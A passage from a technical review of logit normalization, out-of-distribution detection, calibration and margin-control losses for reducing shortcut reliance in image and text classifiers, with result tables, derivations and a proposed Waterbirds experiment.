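| Scenes, resized (LSUN-R) | 42.5% | 10.9% | 82.2% | 68.7% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 46.6% | 12.3% | 84.5% | 71.5% |
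| Scenes (Places365) | 60.2% | 31.6% | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| Average | 49.5% | 15.7% | 79.8% | 58.5% |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 was large and consistent, and two other architectures showed similar gains. On CIFAR-100, much of the average gain came from the cropped scenes and the house numbers, and the rate for Places365 hardly changed. Classification accuracy was almost the same with both losses. On CIFAR-10, it was 94.7% with LogitNorm and 94.8% with cross-entropy.

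Part of the problem is using softmax probability as the measure of confidence. The energy score instead uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which keeps information about their overall size that softmax discards. With this score, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an FPR95 of 26.8% without retraining. The energy score thus gave about two thirds of the improvement that LogitNorm achieved with softmax probabilities on CIFAR-10, and less than half on CIFAR-100.

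The calibration results depend heavily on a correction made after training. This correction, called temperature scaling in the table, divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data.

| Expected calibration error | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, raw logits | 3.2% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.66% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-100, raw logits | 11.7% | 70.5% |
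| CIFAR-100, temperature scaling | 2.2% | 1.7% |

Without temperature scaling, the LogitNorm network is severely underconfident. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 95%, so a calibration error of 67% implies an average confidence of roughly 28%. In an example from Wei and colleagues, LogitNorm gives a familiar image 66% confidence and an unfamiliar one 14%, while ordinary training gives both 100%. But 66% confidence requires a logit norm of at least 2.7, almost twice the average, so the familiar image is unusually clear. LogitNorm improves calibration only after temperature scaling, and then its advantage is half a percentage point or less.

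### Harder tests

Five of the six collections in the 2022 experiments show scenes or textures and the sixth shows digits, so all look quite unlike the objects in CIFAR-10. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a standard benchmark that separates such "far" cases from "near" ones, which are harder to detect. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near cases are photographs of other kinds of objects, such as bottles and apples. The benchmark also excludes LSUN-R because its images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. Excluding LSUN-R from the earlier result would make little difference, as the CIFAR-10 averages would be 50.9% and 16.6%.

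The distinction between near and far cases matters much more. The next table gives the AUROC in percent, which here is the probability that a familiar image receives higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. Confidence is again the highest softmax probability. ImageNet-1K contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 contains 200 of those classes. The last column shows results for an extension of LogitNorm from *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

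| Training data and test | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | Extended LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.0 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 85.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 |

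LogitNorm improves far detection on all four datasets, but it improves near detection only on CIFAR-10 and slightly worsens it on the other three. The large logits that ordinary training produces therefore can't be the main reason networks confuse unfamiliar objects with similar known ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best on every dataset. On ImageNet-1K, a method called ASH outperformed LogitNorm, reaching 78.2 on near cases and 95.7 on far ones. ASH modifies the internal features of an ordinary cross-entropy network at test time, so it doesn't change the training loss.

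### Feature collapse

Ding and colleagues looked for weaknesses of LogitNorm in the features $z$, the numbers that a network's last layer converts into logits. They found that when a network is trained with LogitNorm on CIFAR-10, its features vary mostly along a few directions and have almost no variance along many others. They call this dimensional collapse and suspect that it discards information useful for classification and for other detection scores. When they combined LogitNorm with ReAct, which clips unusually large features, ReAct's detection got much worse on some datasets.

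They also describe an origin collapse, in which the features of unfamiliar images cluster near zero. To show this, they trained a CIFAR-10 network with only two features and plotted them for images of house numbers. The clustering appeared even with ordinary cross-entropy, so the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs exists without LogitNorm, which probably amplifies it.

Ding and colleagues prove that the logit norm is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector when the last layer stretches all directions by similar amounts. Dividing by the logit norm is then nearly the same as dividing by the distance from the origin. They argue that this encourages features to collapse toward the origin, and they propose dividing by the average distance to the decision boundaries instead:

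$$D(z) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq c} \frac{f_c - f_j}{\|w_c - w_j\|}$$

Here $c$ is the predicted class and $w_j$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $j$. This distance is zero wherever all the relevant boundaries meet. With 512 features and ten classes, that region has 503 dimensions, whereas the distance from the origin is zero only at a single point. Ding and colleagues conclude that the new loss leaves the features more room and prevents the collapse. The measured variation is spread more evenly, but the explanation is incomplete because neither loss directly rewards a small distance. LogitNorm does not depend on the length of the logits, so something else, such as weight decay, must pull the features toward the origin.

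The extended loss also brings back some of the growth that LogitNorm was meant to remove. Doubling the last layer's weights and offsets doubles the logits but leaves every decision boundary, and therefore $D(z)$, unchanged. The scaled logits therefore double too, which lowers the loss on correctly classified examples. If all the class weight vectors are a distance $v$ apart, the predicted class's scaled logit exceeds the others by an average of exactly $v$ on every input. The model can still reduce its loss by increasing $v$, although weight decay limits this. Yet extended LogitNorm matches or beats the original in all but one row of the table, where it is only 0.06 points behind. This is further evidence that the benefit comes from how the scaling varies between inputs rather than from a fixed limit on size.

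The new accuracy results are slightly less favorable to the original LogitNorm than the 2022 results. Compared with cross-entropy, LogitNorm lost between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, depending on the dataset and the length of training. The extended version lost at most 0.6 points and sometimes improved accuracy.

Ding and colleagues also claim that their extended method has the lowest calibration error however the logits are scaled, but this does not hold in their own CIFAR-10 results. With raw logits, the error is 3.3% for cross-entropy, 26.7% for the extended method and 58.7% for LogitNorm. The extended method has the lowest error, 1.8%, only when its logits are also divided by $D(z)$ at test time. LogitNorm's error is 4.1% when its logits are normalized as in training, which is close to cross-entropy's 3.3%.

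### Direction and order

Even when the norm of its logit vector is fixed, a network can be confidently wrong if the vector's direction favors one class too strongly. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) attributes some overconfidence to atypical training images whose labels describe them poorly. Its example is a picture of a human body with a horse's head, labelled "horse". Training pushes the direction of the logits toward that label, and the network becomes 95% confident when about 50% would be more sensible. The paper's method scales the logits according to how typical each training image is, and measures confidence from the direction of the logits alone.

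The pattern of the logits also helps detect images from unfamiliar classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examined CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, using the ImageNet classes as the known classes. Images from the known classes had a higher top logit on average than unfamiliar images, and lower logits for the remaining classes. The paper therefore uses the top logit minus the average of the others as its detection score. This score depends on both the length and the direction of the logit vector.

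*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the logits, which doesn't depend on their norm. When a network recognizes a cat, it might usually rank "dog" second and "truck" last. An unfamiliar image that it mistakes for a cat is less likely to produce the same order. *RankOOD* trains a network to reproduce a typical ranking for each class and then combines deviations from that ranking with the sizes of the logits.

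They report that, of 34 other methods including LogitNorm, only Outlier Exposure, which trains on examples of unfamiliar images, had better average detection rates than RankOOD. RankOOD's CIFAR networks trained for 500 epochs, compared with 100 in the standard OpenOOD setup, so longer training may account for part of its lead if the other methods used the standard schedule. LogitNorm remains a common baseline but is no longer among the best-performing methods. Most of this evidence comes from fairly small ResNet image networks, and Ding and colleagues note that nobody had yet tested a training method in OpenOOD on a vision transformer, a newer type of architecture.

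### Unknown classes are not misleading shortcuts

All of these detection tests measure whether a network is less confident on images from classes that were not in its training set. A waterbird on land belongs to a known class, and both the bird and the background resemble things in the training set. The standard tests would treat this image as familiar and count high confidence as a success, even if the network classified it as a landbird. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that a network avoids confident errors caused by a shortcut.

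A variant of the OpenOOD benchmark comes a little closer by adding known classes in unusual forms, such as blurred photographs and drawings, and requiring the detector to accept them. Ding and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet-200. The AUROC for near cases was 54.4 with cross-entropy and 51.9 with LogitNorm, both barely better than chance. LogitNorm hardly changed accuracy on the altered images, which was 44.2%, compared with 43.9% for cross-entropy. However, these images differ from the training set in style or quality and don't pair a known object with a misleading cue.

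Failure detection, the task of telling a network's correct predictions from its errors, is also different from detecting unknown classes. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* reports that methods designed for unknown classes are poorly suited to it. For shortcuts, the relevant comparison is between correct and incorrect predictions within the known classes, separately for the majority and minority groups.

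## Whether normalizing logits changes which feature is used

LogitNorm removes the length of the logits from the training loss. This should make a model use the core feature more if large logits cause it to rely on a shortcut, but if they only make it more confident in its errors, it should keep making the same errors with lower confidence. For linear models, the mathematics suggests that normalization removes one cause of shortcut reliance without adding anything that favors the core feature. Deep networks could behave differently, and there is very little direct evidence about them.

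### What the gradient can change

LogitNorm applies softmax to $g = f/(\tau\|f\|)$, where $f$ is the vector of logits and $\tau$ the temperature. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to $g$ is $p - e_y$, the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct class. To get the gradient with respect to $f$, the chain rule also needs the effect of a small change in $f$ on $g$:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial f} = \frac{1}{\tau\|f\|}\left(I - \hat f \hat f^{\top}\right), \qquad \hat f = \frac{f}{\|f\|}$$

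The identity matrix $I$ gives the direct effect of changing $f$, and subtracting $\hat f\hat f^\top$ removes the part that dividing by $\|f\|$ cancels. Multiplying by $p - e_y$ gives the gradient from the previous section. This gradient has no component along $f$, because $(I - \hat f\hat f^\top)f = f - \hat f\,\|f\| = 0$, so lengthening the logit vector does not lower the loss on any example.

### Two classes

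In a binary task, suppose the model computes one score $s$ and uses the logits $(s, -s)$. If the first class is correct, $p - e_y$ equals the probability of the wrong class times $(-1, 1)$. This vector lies along the line through $f$, so the matrix removes all of it and the gradient is exactly zero. The normalized logits can take only two values, and so can the loss:

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-\sqrt2/\tau}\right) \text{ if the prediction is right}, \qquad L = \log\left(1 + e^{\sqrt2/\tau}\right) \text{ if it is wrong}$$

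At $\tau = 0.04$, the setting for CIFAR-10, these values are about $4\times10^{-16}$ and 35.4. The average loss is then essentially 35.4 times the error rate. It changes only where a prediction flips and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent cannot lower it.

The worked example on margins compared a separator that uses only the core feature with one that uses the shortcut and memorizes the exceptions. Both classify the whole training set correctly, so they have the same LogitNorm loss. Cross-entropy gives the shortcut separator an advantage. If both weight vectors have length 2, the smallest margin is 2 for the core-only separator and 5.7 for the shortcut separator, and the losses on those examples are 0.127 and 0.0035. LogitNorm removes this advantage, but its loss would be just as low for a model that gets almost every new minority example wrong.

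With cross-entropy, a small penalty on the weights favors the separator with the largest margins relative to its weight norm. The penalty wouldn't distinguish between separators with the same loss under LogitNorm, because the weights of any separator can shrink toward zero without raising that loss.

Real binary networks usually have two free outputs, which can share an offset $a$, so that the logits are $(a+s, a-s)$. Softmax ignores the offset, but it does affect the norm. The gap between the normalized logits becomes

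$$\frac{\sqrt2\, s}{\tau\sqrt{a^2 + s^2}}$$

and the gradient is no longer zero. While $s$ is much smaller than $a$, the gap is about $35s/|a|$ at $\tau = 0.04$, so the loss is close to ordinary logistic loss on magnified scores. A shortcut that gains an early lead under cross-entropy could gain one here for the same reason. The loss also flattens quickly. It is 0.03 when the score is a tenth of the offset and 0.00004 when it is three tenths.

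### Three or more classes

With more classes, the direction of the logits carries more information. The loss is lowest when the correct logit is positive and the others are all equal and negative, as in $(2, -1, -1)$ for three classes. But LogitNorm rescales each example's logits separately, so $(0.2, -0.1, -0.1)$ has the same loss.

A model can use this freedom to rely on a shortcut. Suppose the core feature contributes 12.5% of the majority logits and the shortcut 87.5%, as in the worked example. Majority examples of class 1 have logits $(2, -1, -1)$. Memorization can correct the logits of a minority example of class 1 whose shortcut indicates class 2, as follows.

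| Contribution | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 (shortcut) | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Shortcut | −0.875 | 1.75 | −0.875 |
| Memorization | 0.825 | −1.725 | 0.9 |
| Total | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The correct logit leads by 3 on the majority example and by 0.3 on the minority example, yet LogitNorm gives both the lowest possible loss. Cross-entropy on the raw logits would be 0.09 for the majority example and 0.91 for the minority example. On a new minority input, the memorized part is missing and the logits are $(-0.625, 1.625, -1)$, so the model predicts class 2.

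Puli and colleagues prove that, in their linear task with fewer weights than examples, a classifier with the same margin on every training example must use the core feature alone. This guarantee doesn't apply to LogitNorm, because the proof concerns raw margins and LogitNorm equalizes margins only after dividing each one by a different number.

Normalization also does not remove the flattening of the loss that, according to the early-learning account, leaves too little gradient for learning the core feature. Suppose there are ten classes, $\tau = 0.04$, and the correct component of $\hat f$ exceeds each of the others by 0.3, which is less than a third of the largest possible lead. The correct class already has a training probability of 0.995, so $p - e_y$ is close to zero and the example has little influence on further learning.

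### Ranking errors below correct answers

A model that still relies on the shortcut would be less harmful if its errors had lower confidence than its correct answers. In the worked example with ten minority training examples, the shortcut separator gives test inputs an average margin of 1 in the majority group and −0.75 in the minority group. If each test input also has standard normal noise in every noise dimension, the noise adds a random term with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.102} = 0.32$ to the score, because the memorization weights have a squared length of 0.102.

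The model then gets 99.9% of the majority group right and 99% of the minority group wrong. In a binary task, confidence depends only on the size of the score, which averages 1 for majority answers and 0.75 for minority errors. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a majority answer outranks a minority error with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1 - 0.75}{0.45}\right) \approx 0.71$$

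where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This is also approximately the AUROC, because nearly all the correct answers come from the majority group and nearly all the errors from the minority group. A threshold that accepts 95% of the majority answers would accept about 81% of the minority errors.

Dividing all the scores by one temperature can't improve the AUROC, because in a binary task it preserves the order of the inputs. On a test set split evenly between the groups, a temperature of about 3.5 minimizes cross-entropy. It lowers the confidence of a typical majority answer to 0.57 and that of a typical minority error to 0.55. These probabilities are closer to the model's accuracy, which is only about one half, but the AUROC is still 0.71.

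Dividing each input's logits by their norm at test time would make the ranking worse. The logits $(s, -s)$ always have the same length after normalization, so every prediction would have the same confidence and the AUROC would fall to 0.5. Wei and colleagues' method uses the network's raw logits at test time, so any improvement in the ranking must come from how training changes those logits.

### Normalizing after training

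With many classes, changing the logits after training can improve the ranking considerably. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested this on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They subtracted the mean from each logit vector, divided the result by its $p$-norm, and used the largest resulting value as the confidence. The $p$-norm is Euclidean length when $p = 2$, and a larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest logits. They tuned $p$ on 5,000 images from the validation set and tested on the other 45,000.

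Ranking improved noticeably for 58 of the 84 classifiers and hardly at all for the other 26. The table shows one classifier of each kind. A value of 0 means every correct prediction ranks above every error, and a random order would give a value of 1.

| Confidence measure | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax, temperature tuned on the log loss | 0.351 | 0.185 |
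| Softmax, temperature tuned for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest logit after $p$-norm normalization | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, one well-chosen temperature achieves most of the improvement. This is consistent with the binary result because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A low temperature makes confidence depend mainly on the gap between the two largest logits, while a higher one lets hundreds of small logits affect the ranking of predictions. A binary task has no other logits to discount. After Cattelan and Silva's centering step, two logits always have the form $(s, -s)$, so the largest normalized value is $2^{-1/p}$ for every input and their method can't rank binary predictions.

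Cattelan and Silva found that models with very high softmax probabilities tended to rank their errors well, and that those with more moderate probabilities had the most to gain from normalization. This contradicted their initial expectation that normalization would help because large logits would mark regions where a model had become overconfident. They conclude that underconfidence can be the problem, and suspect that it comes from training techniques that soften the labels, such as label smoothing.

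Their results also give little support for using the Euclidean norm in particular. With $p = 2$, the largest normalized logit improved the ranking measure by an average of 0.015, compared with 0.069 when they tuned $p$ for each model. These averages count models with negligible or negative gains as zero. Applying softmax to the normalized logits with a tuned temperature raised the gain at $p = 2$ to 0.065, but tuning the temperature without normalization gave 0.058.

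The gains also appeared on corrupted images. At the second of five corruption levels, a ResNet-50 could classify 58.6% of the images while keeping its original accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 52.3% of them using ordinary softmax confidence. The predicted classes didn't change, so the benefit came entirely from choosing which predictions to withhold. Cattelan and Silva did not study training with LogitNorm, which they stress is a different technique with different effects.

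### Tests on shortcut data

No published comparison of LogitNorm and cross-entropy appears to report accuracy and confidence by group on Waterbirds, CelebA or similar data. The closest tests measure whether a network trained on such data recognizes that an image is unfamiliar when it contains the shortcut, such as a water scene without any of the known birds. A network that relies on the background will be confident about this image, even though the core feature is missing.

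*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) found that unfamiliar images are much harder to detect when they contain the shortcut feature. It compared five detection methods on networks trained with cross-entropy. For Waterbirds, between 58% and 77% of the unfamiliar images with familiar backgrounds were mistaken for familiar ones, compared with between 1% and 48% of the other unfamiliar images. For CelebA, the unfamiliar images showed bald men, who have no hair colour to classify. The network labelled 86.5% of them as grey-haired, the hair colour associated with men in that version of the dataset.

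*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) included LogitNorm in a similar comparison. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better) and AUROC, both in percent. Both methods use the highest softmax probability as the confidence.

| Training data and unfamiliar images | FPR95, cross-entropy | FPR95, LogitNorm | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, with the shortcut | 60.4 | 64.2 | 77.2 | 73.9 |
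| Waterbirds, other images | 50.9 | 57.2 | 79.8 | 77.1 |
| CelebA, with the shortcut | 56.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.9 | 14.0 | 91.1 | 96.5 |

LogitNorm again helped on the CIFAR datasets, but not on Waterbirds or CelebA. The difference in FPR95 for Waterbirds images with the shortcut is about as large as the variation between training runs, which was 4.2 points for LogitNorm. The drop in AUROC is clearer, because AUROC varied by less than one point. The FPR95 of 100% on CelebA probably overstates the failure, since the AUROC was 81.6 and most familiar images still received higher confidence than most unfamiliar ones. An FPR95 of 100% means that at least 5% of familiar images received confidence no higher than the lowest for any unfamiliar image, which tied confidence values could cause.

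The shortcut does not explain all of LogitNorm's weaker results. On Waterbirds, LogitNorm also did worse on unfamiliar images without the shortcut. Both Waterbirds and CelebA are binary tasks, where the analysis above suggests that LogitNorm provides little useful training signal. LogitNorm was also worse than cross-entropy on two datasets with many similar classes. Its FPR95 was 70.3% against 63.8% for aircraft, and 62.5% against 58.2% for cars. Regmi notes that many methods that change training failed to match the cross-entropy baseline on cars.

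The comparison also included temperature scaling, which changed the FPR95 from 60.41% to 60.37% and the AUROC from 77.18 to 77.19 on Waterbirds images with the shortcut. In exact arithmetic, neither would change. The small differences may come from rounding, since a computer can store several very high probabilities as the same number.

Other methods did much better on Waterbirds. ASH, which modifies the features of an ordinary cross-entropy network at test time, lowered the FPR95 from 60.4% to 36.7%. The network's features therefore contained information about unfamiliar birds that its softmax confidence did not reflect. But on CelebA, ASH was slightly worse than ordinary confidence, with an FPR95 of 58.5%.

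Regmi's own method reached 11.4% on Waterbirds and 42.6% on CelebA. It alters the pixels that most affect the correct class's logit, leaves most of the background intact, and trains the network to be uncertain about the result. It also fixes the length of the feature vectors, with the same aim as LogitNorm of limiting overconfidence. Unlike LogitNorm, it uses the altered images to teach the network directly that a background without a bird is weak evidence. Detection improved, but average classification accuracy on Waterbirds was almost unchanged, at 93.6% compared with the baseline's 93.7%.

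### Reasons to normalize anyway

Even if normalization only rescales confidence, it is useful when someone has fixed a confidence threshold in advance. Suppose a hospital refers every prediction with confidence below 0.9 to a doctor. In the binary worked example, the scale of the scores strongly affects the share of predictions that avoid referral.

| Scores multiplied by | Majority answers accepted | Minority errors accepted |
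|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 96% |
| 5 | 96% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 65% | 35% |
| 1 | almost none | almost none |

Reducing the scale from 10 to 2.5 would prevent nearly two thirds of the minority errors from being accepted, but it would also refer about a third of the correct majority answers. That could be worthwhile if errors are serious, but the hospital could get exactly the same result without retraining the model by dividing the original scores by 4 or raising the threshold. LogitNorm's raw confidence is so low on CIFAR-10 that a threshold of 0.9 would refer every typical image, so it would need adjusting first.

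A more interesting defence is that the linear analysis treats the features as given, while a deep network learns its features and the loss can influence which ones it learns. There is good evidence that normalization has some such effect. Ding and colleagues found that features vary along fewer directions after training with LogitNorm and that accuracy was unstable during training on ImageNet-200. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kornblith and colleagues in which several losses, including logit normalization, improved accuracy on ImageNet but produced features that transferred less well to other tasks.

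*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with high softmax temperatures and tracked the rank of the outputs, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. The rank of the probabilities grew because the logits became longer, not because the logits varied in more directions. This suggests that a network that can lengthen its logits may have less need to learn additional features. LogitNorm prevents this by fixing the logits' length, although its low temperature also makes that length large, and the experiments didn't test shortcut features.

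The factor $1/\|f\|$ in the gradient could also help the minority group, because it gives more influence to examples whose logits have a small norm. The norm is smaller in the minority group because the core feature and the shortcut disagree there, so their contributions partly cancel. In the three-class example, the norm without memorization is 2.45 in the majority group and 2.01 in the minority group, so the factor gives each minority example about 1.2 times as much influence as a majority example. This is a small correction when the majority outnumbers the minority 19 to 1.

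None of these effects specifically favors the core feature. A network with fewer feature directions might as easily drop details of the bird as the background. Whether normalization helps with shortcuts in deep networks therefore has to be tested experimentally.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to train identical networks on Waterbirds, one with cross-entropy and one with LogitNorm, and compare their accuracy in each group. A third network, trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on the logit norm, should be included to separate the effect of normalization from that of small logits. After training, researchers would divide each network's logits by a constant chosen to give all three networks the same average confidence, which would make the remaining differences in confidence easier to interpret.

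Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show how strongly a network relies on the background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested a trained network on images of the bird alone and the background alone, and found that the two sets of logits approximately add up to the logits for the complete image. Researchers could therefore measure reliance on the background as the ratio of the background's contribution to the bird's contribution in the gap between the two classes' logits. This ratio doesn't change when all the logits shrink by the same factor. The result also makes it reasonable to model real networks on this dataset by adding core and shortcut contributions, as the worked example does.

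Experiments should also vary the strength of the shortcut. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) provides a baseline for ordinary training on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background.

| Correlation in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70% | 84.4% |
| 90% | 76.4% |
| 95% | 71.3% |
| 99% | 48.7% |
| 100% | 30.3% |

If LogitNorm changes which feature the network uses, worst-group accuracy should fall less steeply as the correlation rises, and the background should contribute a smaller share of the logits. If it only rescales confidence, the fall in accuracy and the background's share should stay about the same. When the correlation is 100%, there are no exceptions to memorize, so this case would also help show how much any benefit depends on memorization. Both losses need the same training schedule, because this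 baseline's worst-group accuracy at 95% correlation is 11 percentage points above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for networks trained until they fitted the data.

Detecting unfamiliar images could be a secondary test. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses training sets with correlations of 50% and 90%. With two equally common backgrounds, the background does not predict the class at 50%, so there is no shortcut. If a LogitNorm network does worse even there, it probably has some other problem, such as having only two classes. A ten-class test, such as digits whose color usually matches the label, would help distinguish the effect of the shortcut from that of having few classes.

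The validation data matters because it is used to choose $\tau$ and decide when to stop training. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports that the standard Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, while the version that Holstege and colleagues used has only 13. With 13 images, one error changes the group's accuracy by almost 8 percentage points. The standard test set has 642 such images, so the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 2 points. A gain of 5 points or more should therefore be detectable with several training runs. For the group analysis, whether accuracy rises or falls, and by how much, would matter more than any change in average confidence.

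## Whether changing the margin objective removes shortcut reliance

If margin maximization causes shortcut reliance, training with a loss that has a different implicit bias should reduce it. Researchers have tried losses that reward equal margins on all training examples and losses that require larger margins on the minority group. Both raise worst-group accuracy on standard datasets, but the theory behind equal margins doesn't cover models that can memorize the training examples where the shortcut fails.

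### Why equal margins can exclude the shortcut

The max-margin separator sets only a minimum for the training margins, so some can be much larger than others. Puli and colleagues consider a stricter condition, that all margins equal the same positive number $b$. A model that uses only the core feature can always meet this condition, because that feature is the label. By their second theorem, no other linear model can meet it in their linear task when there are fewer dimensions than training examples.

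With the shortcut weight $w_z$, the core weight $w_y$ and the noise weights $w_e$, the condition for training example $i$ is

$$\pm B w_z + w_y + w_e \cdot (y_i\delta_i) = b$$

where the sign is plus in the majority group and minus in the minority group. This gives one equation per example and one unknown per dimension. The core-only model, with $w_y = b$ and all other weights zero, solves all the equations.

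Any other solution would have to use the noise, the shortcut or both. If it used the noise, the noise term would have to take one value on all majority examples and one on all minority examples. Some choice of weights can achieve this for as many examples as the model has dimensions, but each further example has new random noise, which has zero probability of giving exactly the required value. The noise weights must therefore be zero, which leaves $w_y + Bw_z = b$ for the majority and $w_y - Bw_z = b$ for the minority. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $w_z = 0$.

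The argument requires at least one minority example. Without one, there is no second equation, and the model can divide the margin between the two features in any way.

### Four margin-control losses

To make gradient descent seek equal margins, Puli and colleagues use losses that fall until the margin reaches some threshold and then rise. They call this approach margin control. With $m = yf(x)$ for the margin, $\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$ for the logistic loss and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, the four losses are

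$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{σ-damp:}\quad & \ell\big(m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))\big)\\
\text{σ-stitch:}\quad & \ell(m)\ \text{if } m \leq u, \qquad \ell(2u-m)\ \text{if } m > u\\
\text{log penalty:}\quad & \ell(m) + \lambda\log(1+f(x)^2)\\
\text{squared-logit penalty:}\quad & \ell(m) + \lambda f(x)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

In σ-damp, the factor $1-\sigma(m/T)$ shrinks as the margin grows, so the damped margin rises and then falls. It peaks at $0.278T$, when the actual margin is about $1.28T$. The σ-stitch loss is ordinary logistic loss up to the threshold $u$ and the mirror image of that loss beyond $u$. The squared-logit penalty is the spectral decoupling mentioned earlier.

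The losses differ in how strongly they discourage large margins, as the following values for typical settings show.

| Loss | Setting | Margin with the lowest loss | Probability of the right label there | Lowest loss | Loss at margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-damp | $T = 2$ | 2.56 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| σ-stitch | $u = 2$ | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 6.0 |
| Log penalty | $\lambda = 0.1$ | 2.65 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
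| Squared-logit penalty | $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 10.0 |

The σ-damp loss never exceeds 0.69 for a positive margin. Its slope is nearly zero when the margin is very large, so it would barely pull back an example that far overshoots the threshold. The squared-logit penalty pulls harder the further an example overshoots.

Each loss has its minimum at one particular margin. A core-only model can give every training example that margin, so any model with the lowest possible total loss must also have equal margins. If such a model has fewer dimensions than examples, the theorem implies that it does not use the shortcut.

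Puli and colleagues tested the losses on the linear task where cross-entropy training had failed. σ-stitch and the two penalties each reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 epochs, and σ-damp came close. Training loss stayed similar in the majority and minority groups. The losses also brought their two-layer network to 100%, compared with less than 40% for cross-entropy.

These results show that the choice of loss matters, but they don't establish that margin maximization caused the original failure. The cross-entropy model may still have been far from the max-margin direction, which it approaches slowly, and a loss with a minimum at finite weights avoids that slow convergence.

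Margin control also counteracts the process that the early-learning account describes. Once the majority examples overshoot the threshold, they start to lower the shortcut weight. Minority examples are still below the threshold, so they also lower the shortcut weight while raising the core weight. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed the squared-logit penalty to stop one feature from starving another, and Puli and colleagues recommend it because it equalizes margins, so its success fits both explanations.

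### Results on real datasets

Puli and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and mentions of demographic groups act as shortcuts. They compared margin control with cross-entropy and with two methods that train twice. Just Train Twice trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast uses a first model to guess the groups, then trains a second to represent examples of the same class similarly across groups.

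None of these methods uses group labels during training, but researchers usually tune them on a validation set that has group labels, choosing the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy. Puli and colleagues also tuned them without group labels, choosing settings by accuracy averaged over the classes. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over two random seeds.

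| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Best margin-control loss | Just Train Twice | Correct-n-Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tuned with group labels* | | | | |
| Waterbirds | 70.8 ± 2.4 | 80.5 ± 1.4 (squared logit) | 71.7 ± 4.0 | 68.0 ± 1.8 |
| CelebA | 72.8 ± 9.4 | 82.8 ± 1.1 (log penalty) | 75.2 ± 4.6 | 81.1 ± 0.6 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 ± 0.4 | 69.9 ± 1.1 (squared logit) | 69.9 ± 0.4 | 68.8 ± 0.2 |
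| *Tuned without group labels* | | | | |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 ± 2.1 | 78.7 ± 1.4 (squared logit) | 71.7 ± 4.0 | 60.0 ± 8.0 |
| CelebA | 57.5 ± 5.8 | 76.7 ± 0.6 (σ-stitch) | 53.3 ± 3.3 | 67.8 ± 0.6 |
| CivilComments | 60.7 ± 1.5 | 67.8 ± 1.3 (squared logit) | 53.4 ± 2.1 | 61.4 ± 1.9 |

Picking the best of four losses slightly inflates the results for margin control, but even the weakest of the four beat cross-entropy by 5.1 points on Waterbirds, 6.6 on CelebA and 7.7 on CivilComments when group labels were available for tuning. The advantage over the two-stage methods is clearest without group labels. Margin control also takes less compute than those methods, since an epoch takes as long as with cross-entropy.

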